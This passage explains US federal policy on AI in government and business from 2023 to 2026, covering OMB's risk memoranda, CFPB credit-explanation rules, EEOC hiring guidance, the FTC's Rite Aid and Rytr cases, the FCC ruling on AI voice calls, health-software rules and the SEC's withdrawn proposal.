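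In an invented version that uses a single fact, z = −3 + 0.8 × the number of hospital stays in the past year. A pocket calculator is enough to work out that a veteran with no stays has a risk of about 5 percent and one with two stays has a risk of about 20 percent.

M-24-10 still covered such a model. OMB wrote that no system was too simple to be covered, and it listed health-risk assessments under both categories. The memorandum excluded systems that only follow rules written by people. If a committee of doctors had chosen the same weights by hand, the formula would apparently have been excluded, even though its effect on patients would have been the same.

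Before using the score, the department had to write an impact assessment stating the model's purpose, expected benefits, risks and the quality of its data. It also had to test the model in conditions similar to how staff would use it. Officials who had not helped develop the model then had to review the results. If the benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" the risks, the department was not supposed to use it.

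Because the score was also presumed to affect rights, the department had to compare its accuracy across demographic groups. If it flagged 80 of every 100 men who were later hospitalized but only 60 of every 100 such women, one possible cause would be that women had used the department's hospitals less in the past, so their records understated their needs. The department would have had to correct the gap if it produced unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the department could not adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it had to stop using the score for decisions, as far as the law allowed.

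While the model was in use, the department also had to monitor it, retest it at least once a year, train the staff who relied on it and tell the public about it in plain language. It had to notify people when AI contributed to a decision against them and, where practicable, offer a human review and a way to opt out. These last duties suit a refused benefit better than a ranking, since a veteran who gets no call because of a low score may never learn that there was a decision to appeal.

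#### Exemptions and the duty to stop

Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply or stop using the system. They could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. An agency's chief AI officer could also waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that meeting the requirement would increase overall risks to safety or rights, or would unacceptably obstruct critical operations. The officer had to report each waiver to OMB within 30 days, and the agency had to publish a summary where the law allowed.

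The chief AI officer could also decide that a system did not belong on OMB's lists. For the veterans' score, this would depend on how staff used it. The score was plainly a principal basis for deciding whom to call if nurses called everyone above a certain score, but the department could argue that it was not if they read it alongside a full medical record. Because the same officer was responsible for promoting AI in the agency, publishing these decisions was an important check.

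### The 2025 replacement

OMB's memo M-24-10 remained in force after Trump revoked Executive Order 14110. Laws from 2020 and 2022 required OMB to issue guidance on government use of AI, so Trump's officials could not rescind the memo without replacing it.

On 3 April 2025 OMB issued the replacement, M-25-21, under the title *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The White House (2025) quoted Greg Barbaccia, of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer, blaming slow adoption of AI largely on bureaucracy and outdated purchasing. OMB kept much of the original memorandum but merged its two categories of AI into one, "high-impact" AI, and cut the text from about 14,700 words to 9,700.

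| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Categories | Safety-impacting and rights-impacting | High-impact |
| Deadline | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |
| Testing, impact assessment and independent review | Required | Required |
| Comparison of accuracy across demographic groups | Required for rights-impacting AI | No separate requirement |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Required for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
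| Human review or appeal | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | When appropriate |
| Option to choose a human instead | Where practicable, for rights-impacting AI | Dropped |
| Small pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt on certain conditions |
| Systems that do not comply | Agency must stop using them | Agency must stop using them |

Friedler and Selbst found the continuity more striking than the changes. OMB kept the definition of AI, including the statement that no system is too simple to qualify, so a score that determined which veterans received extra care would still count as high-impact. The department would still have to test it and consider its effects on civil rights.

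However, the changes weaken the position of the people affected. A right to appeal is of little use to someone who does not know that AI played a part in a decision. OMB also removed election systems and many uses in education from the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, although an agency must still apply the safeguards if such a system meets the general definition. An agency official can now decide that a system still on the list is not high-impact by sending the chief AI officer a written explanation, which OMB sees only if it asks. Under M-24-10, the chief AI officer had to make the decision and report it to OMB within 30 days. The Federation of American Scientists described the new approach as more flexible and led more by the agencies.

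### Purchasing and national security

Agencies buy much of their AI from private companies, which may not want to reveal their data or code. OMB memorandum M-24-18, issued in September 2024, required agencies to ensure that the AI they bought complied with M-24-10 if it affected rights or safety. This gave vendors a commercial reason to supply the information agencies needed for their tests, though neither memorandum bound private companies directly. OMB replaced M-24-18 with M-25-22 in April 2025, but contracts must still ensure compliance with the safeguards for high-impact AI. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors could have trouble telling when in a purchase to carry out the assessments.

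M-24-10 did not apply to AI in national security systems, such as those for intelligence or military command. Biden addressed those systems in a national security memorandum on 24 October 2024. An accompanying framework required risk assessments, testing and human oversight for high-impact uses. It also banned some uses, including tracking people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights and removing human control from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons.

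The memorandum also made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact for companies that wanted their models tested. The memorandum was not among the orders and memoranda that Trump revoked on 20 January 2025, but that day he told his national security adviser to review all of Biden's national security memoranda and recommend which to rescind.

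## Existing law applied to AI in lending, hiring, health care, investment and phone calls

Most companies that use AI neither train large models nor run government programmes, so the proposed reporting rule and the budget office's memoranda did not concern them, but older laws did. In April 2023 the heads of four enforcement agencies (Chopra, Clarke and colleagues) wrote in *Joint Statement on Enforcement Efforts Against Discrimination and Bias in Automated Systems* that "existing legal authorities apply to the use of automated systems" just as they apply to other practices. For example, an employer may not use software that rejects applicants because of their race.

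The four agencies were the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Their leaders said software could lead to unlawful discrimination when training data carries over past bias, when a model is too opaque for anyone to check, or when a developer misjudges where customers will use a product. They also noted that the statement created no new rights or obligations. Its practical value therefore depended on what the older laws required and who enforced them.

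### A refused loan

In their 2021 request to banks, regulators asked how a lender could identify the reasons for refusing credit when a model made the decision. The CFPB answered in two circulars, which are guidance for the officials who enforce consumer finance law. Both interpret Regulation B, the binding rule under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Under that rule, a lender must give specific reasons that accurately describe the factors it used. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score is not enough.

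Under the first circular, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022), a lender that cannot work out why its model refused someone may not use the model for that decision, however complex the model is.

Suppose a freelance musician applies for a loan. The lender's model gives her a score of 590, and she needs 620. To find out why she fell short, the lender can change one detail of her application at a time to match a typical approved applicant's and run the model again. These figures are invented.

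| Detail replaced | New score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 632 | +42 |
| Time at current address | 601 | +11 |
| Income | 596 | +6 |

A lender might refuse a musician credit mainly because of her occupation. The CFPB's sample refusal form has no box for occupation, so the lender might tick "income insufficient for amount of credit requested", since occupation affects future earnings. The bureau considered almost exactly this case in its second circular, *Adverse action notification requirements* (2023), and concluded that the income box would probably not satisfy the law. The lender should tick "other" and write in the real reason, but it does not have to explain why its model gives musicians lower scores.

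The same duty applies when a lender cuts an existing customer's credit limit. If the model based the cut on where the customer shops, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague a reason, and the lender would need to name something like the type of shop or goods.

In real models, details interact, so changing occupation and address together may raise the score by much more or less than 53 points. A different "typical" applicant could also produce a different ranking. The CFPB acknowledged in a footnote that such after-the-fact explanations only approximate a model. Lenders still had to check that the approximation was accurate, which the bureau said might be impossible for some models. That requirement could force a lender to use a less accurate model that it can explain, but explanations let applicants spot mistakes, such as a wrong occupation in their records.

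On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with 65 other guidance documents. Its notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025), identified no specific error in either circular. The bureau said it would now keep only guidance that was necessary and reduced compliance burdens, and that it was cutting its enforcement back to what statutes required. It also said the withdrawals were "not necessarily final".

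The musician still has a right to an explanation, because that right comes from the act and Regulation B. She can still sue the lender, but she is less likely to get help from the federal government. NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation, published advice for lawyers on using the withdrawn interpretations in court. A judge may find their reasoning persuasive but does not have to follow it.

The CFPB later went further and amended Regulation B itself. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a final rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 removed the "effects test", also called disparate impact. Under that test, a lending policy could be unlawful if it hurt one racial group more than another without a good business reason, even if nobody intended it. The test mattered a great deal for algorithms because a model that never sees an applicant's race can still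 reject Black applicants more often, since details such as postcode and shopping habits are correlated with race. A lender that deliberately uses postcode as a stand-in for race still breaks the law, but intent is hard to prove when a model has found the pattern by itself.

The CFPB argued that the 1974 act bans discrimination but does not mention effects. The Supreme Court has never settled whether claims based on effects are allowed in credit cases. In 2015 it accepted such claims under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages. On 29 October 2026 the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to stop the changes. Rouzer (2026) reported the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs.

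### Hiring software

The EEOC also issued guidance, explaining in May 2022 how the Americans with Disabilities Act applies to hiring software. A test taken on a keyboard, for example, might screen out someone with limited use of her hands who could do the job well. In May 2023 it covered race and sex discrimination. If software passes 60 percent of white applicants and 30 percent of Black applicants, the second rate is half the first, below the four-fifths that officials use as a rough warning line. The EEOC removed both documents from its website in January 2025, and later that year it told staff to close complaints based only on unequal effects. Rejected applicants can still bring such cases themselves, because Congress wrote the ban on unjustified unequal effects in employment into statute in 1991.

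### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC enforces a law that bans "unfair or deceptive" business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. In December 2023 the FTC applied this test to Rite Aid, a drugstore chain.

The FTC alleged that Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores from 2012 to 2020 to look for people it suspected of shoplifting or causing other trouble. Staff added tens of thousands of images to a watchlist, many of them poor-quality pictures from security cameras and employees' phones. When the software reported a match, an employee received an alert, usually with an instruction to approach the customer and ask them to leave. Employees also followed and searched customers, and sometimes called the police.

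The FTC alleged that Rite Aid had not tested the software's accuracy before using it and did not track false matches. In one five-day period, according to the complaint, the system sent more than 900 alerts for a single image, in over 130 stores from New York to Seattle. The FTC also alleged that false alerts were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas than in mainly white ones. Rite Aid settled, so no court ruled on these allegations.

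A large watchlist makes such errors likely even with good software. Suppose the software has a one-in-a-million chance of falsely matching a customer to any one image. If it compares each customer with 30,000 images, about 3 percent of innocent customers will trigger an alert. A store with 1,000 customers a day would get about 30 false alerts a day, probably far more than the real shoplifters it recognised.

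The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security for five years. The company also had to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. For any other automated biometric system, it had to test accuracy first, notify people it added to the database and shut the system down if it could not control the risks. The budget office later placed similar duties on federal agencies, but the FTC imposed these on one company after the harm had happened. Rite Aid closed its last stores in October 2025.

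#### False promises and the Rytr case

On 25 September 2024 the FTC (2024) announced five cases in a campaign called Operation AI Comply. Its chair, Lina Khan, said there was "no AI exemption from the laws on the books" (The Washington Times, 2024). Three of the cases concerned businesses that promised customers easy income from online shops run with AI. One of these businesses, Ascend Ecom, allegedly defrauded people of at least $25 million, according to Akin Gump's *FTC Announces Five Cases Involving Deceptive AI Practices*. Another case was against DoNotPay, which sold a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it worked as well as a human lawyer. The FTC announced that the final order required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

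These four were ordinary deception cases, and commissioners of both parties supported them. But the commissioners split 3 to 2 over Rytr, which sold more than 40 AI writing tools, including one that wrote customer reviews. The FTC alleged that this tool added specific details the user had not supplied, so a review would almost certainly be false if the user posted it. It also alleged that some subscribers had generated hundreds or thousands of reviews. The majority argued that Rytr had given others the means to deceive the public and that offering the tool was unfair. Rytr agreed to stop selling any service for writing reviews.

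Commissioner Ferguson objected that the FTC was treating Rytr, an AI writing tool, as illegal because somebody might use it for fraud (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, 2024). By that reasoning, he wrote, makers of pencils and printers would be liable too. Commissioner Holyoak objected to settlements based on claims that a court would probably reject (*Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, 2024). Ferguson's pencil comparison is weak, because a pencil does not invent details about a product. But the complaint had a serious gap, because it did not allege that anyone had published a false review written with Rytr.

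In December 2025, with Ferguson now chairman, the commission set the order aside. In FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order*, he and the other remaining commissioner relied on the complaint's failure to allege that Rytr had written deceptive marketing itself or knew that its customers were breaking the law. The complaint also claimed that the tool had little or no legitimate use, but the commissioners found this unsupported because a user might want a first draft of a genuine review to edit. They also cited Trump's AI Action Plan, in which the White House had told the FTC to review past orders that burdened AI innovation. Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order* described this as the agency's first action under the plan.

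The commissioners cited the DoNotPay order as an example of enforcement they would continue. *FTC Cracks Down on Deceptive AI Claims and Schemes* (Werner, 2024), as updated in August 2025, reported that the FTC had won permanent bans against the operators of Ascend and another of the online-shop businesses and had shut down the third. So the change of administration mattered much more for companies whose customers might misuse an AI tool than for companies that lied about one.

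The FTC also studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. In January 2025, its staff reported that such deals could make it harder for AI developers to switch cloud providers and for rivals to obtain computing power and talent.

### AI voices on the telephone

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in what sounded like Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, had arranged for someone to clone the voice with AI.

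On 8 February the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone services, announced a ruling that AI-generated voices are "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991, which restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". Callers therefore generally need consent before using one to call mobile phones, and they must identify themselves. People who receive unlawful calls can sue for $500 a call, or up to $1,500 if the caller broke the law knowingly. The ruling did not ban AI voices. Political groups, for example, can still make a limited number of artificial-voice calls to home landlines without consent.

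The New Hampshire case drew attention to the ruling but did not really test it, because the FCC fined Kramer under a different law. In September 2024 it fined him $6 million for making the calls appear to come from a local political figure's number. Lingo Telecom, which carried the calls, agreed to pay $1 million for failing to verify that number properly. In June 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of state charges of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but the acquittal did not cancel the federal fine.

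That same month the Supreme Court held, in a case about faxed advertisements, that trial courts do not have to accept the FCC's reading of the 1991 act. A judge could therefore disagree with the FCC that a cloned voice is "artificial", but that seems unlikely because a cloned voice fits the ordinary meaning of the word.

### New duties in health care

The Biden administration also wrote new binding rules for health care. The Department of Health and Human Services issued HTI-1 (short for "Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability") in January 2024. The rule covers certified health software, including the record systems that nearly all American hospitals use. Certification is voluntary, but few developers can do without it because hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts to their Medicare payments.

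Suppose such a system warns a doctor that a patient is at high risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Since January 2025, if the software company supplied the prediction tool, the doctor has had to be able to open a plain-language description of it. The department listed 31 facts for the description, including:

- who developed the tool and who paid for it;
- what the score means, which patients it is for and when not to use it;
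- which patients' data the developer trained it on, and whether race, sex or age was an input;
- how accurate and fair it was in tests, including tests on data from elsewhere;
- how often the developer checks and updates it.

Outside test results could be especially useful. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked a widely used sepsis tool on their own hospital's patients and found that it missed two thirds of sepsis cases. The rule would not have kept that tool off the market, because the department set no minimum accuracy. A developer could also state that no outside test results were available, which would itself be useful for a hospital to know. The rule required software companies to manage the risks of the tools they supplied and publish a summary of how they did it. Tools that a hospital built or bought elsewhere did not need a completed description, although the software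 had to provide a place for one.

In December 2025 the department proposed removing the disclosure duty as part of a wider cut in certification requirements, which it said would reduce developers' costs. Comments closed on 27 February 2026. The proposal did not suspend the duty.

A second rule, issued in May 2024 under the anti-discrimination section of the Affordable Care Act, applies to hospitals, doctors and insurers that receive federal health funding. Since 1 May 2025 they have had to make reasonable efforts to find out whether the tools they use in patient care use race, sex, age or disability, and to reduce any resulting risk of discrimination. An older formula for kidney function, for example, adjusted the result if the patient was Black, which could make kidney disease look less advanced and delay a place on the transplant list. The rule requires hospitals to look for such problems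 before a patient complains, which the joint statement could not do. In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity but left the one on patient-care tools in place.

The Food and Drug Administration relied mostly on guidance. In December 2024, for example, it issued final guidance on how makers of AI medical devices could get planned software updates approved in advance, and in January 2025 it issued draft guidance on using AI to support applications for new drugs.

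### The securities proposal

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed a new rule on how brokers and investment advisers use predictive technology with their clients, but did not finish it. The SEC's main concern was conflicts of interest. A broker that earns money from each trade, for instance, could train its app to send whichever notifications make customers trade most often, even if frequent trading loses them money.

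The proposal covered any method, from an algorithm to a "correlation matrix", that "optimizes for, predicts, guides, forecasts, or directs investment-related behaviors or outcomes". A firm would have had to check each such technology it used with investors for conflicts of interest. If a conflict put the firm's interest ahead of the investor's, the firm would have had to eliminate it or neutralise its effect, not just disclose it. For example, if a model ranked funds partly by how much the broker earned from them, the broker could have removed its earnings from the model or given them so little weight that they never changed which fund came first.

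This departed from existing law, under which firms can deal with many conflicts of interest by disclosing them. The SEC argued that disclosure works badly when a model adjusts to each customer, changes often and reaches millions of people at once.

Investment firms objected mainly to the breadth of the definition. It did not require a technology to be complex or use AI, so it could include a retirement calculator or a spreadsheet that projects returns. Firms said they would have to review and document thousands of harmless tools and might stop offering some of them. The SEC had already written that a tool that only displayed an account balance would fall outside the rule, and that firms with simple spreadsheets could use simple checks. It also wanted a definition that would not become outdated as technology changed. But a firm would still have had to examine a harmless calculator to show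 that it was harmless, so the objection was a strong one. A narrower rule on features that encourage trading would have been easier to defend.

The SEC withdrew the proposal on 12 June 2025, along with 13 others, and said it would issue a new proposal if it decided to act. Brokers and advisers still have their older duties to act in their clients' interest.

The SEC had more success acting against false claims about AI, which it could do under existing law. In March 2024 it fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000. Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data in an AI model that chose investments, though it had no such model, and Global Predictions had falsely called itself the first regulated AI financial adviser. Such cases continued under Trump. In April 2025 the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a shopping app, alleging that he had raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI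 completed purchases that contract workers were making by hand.
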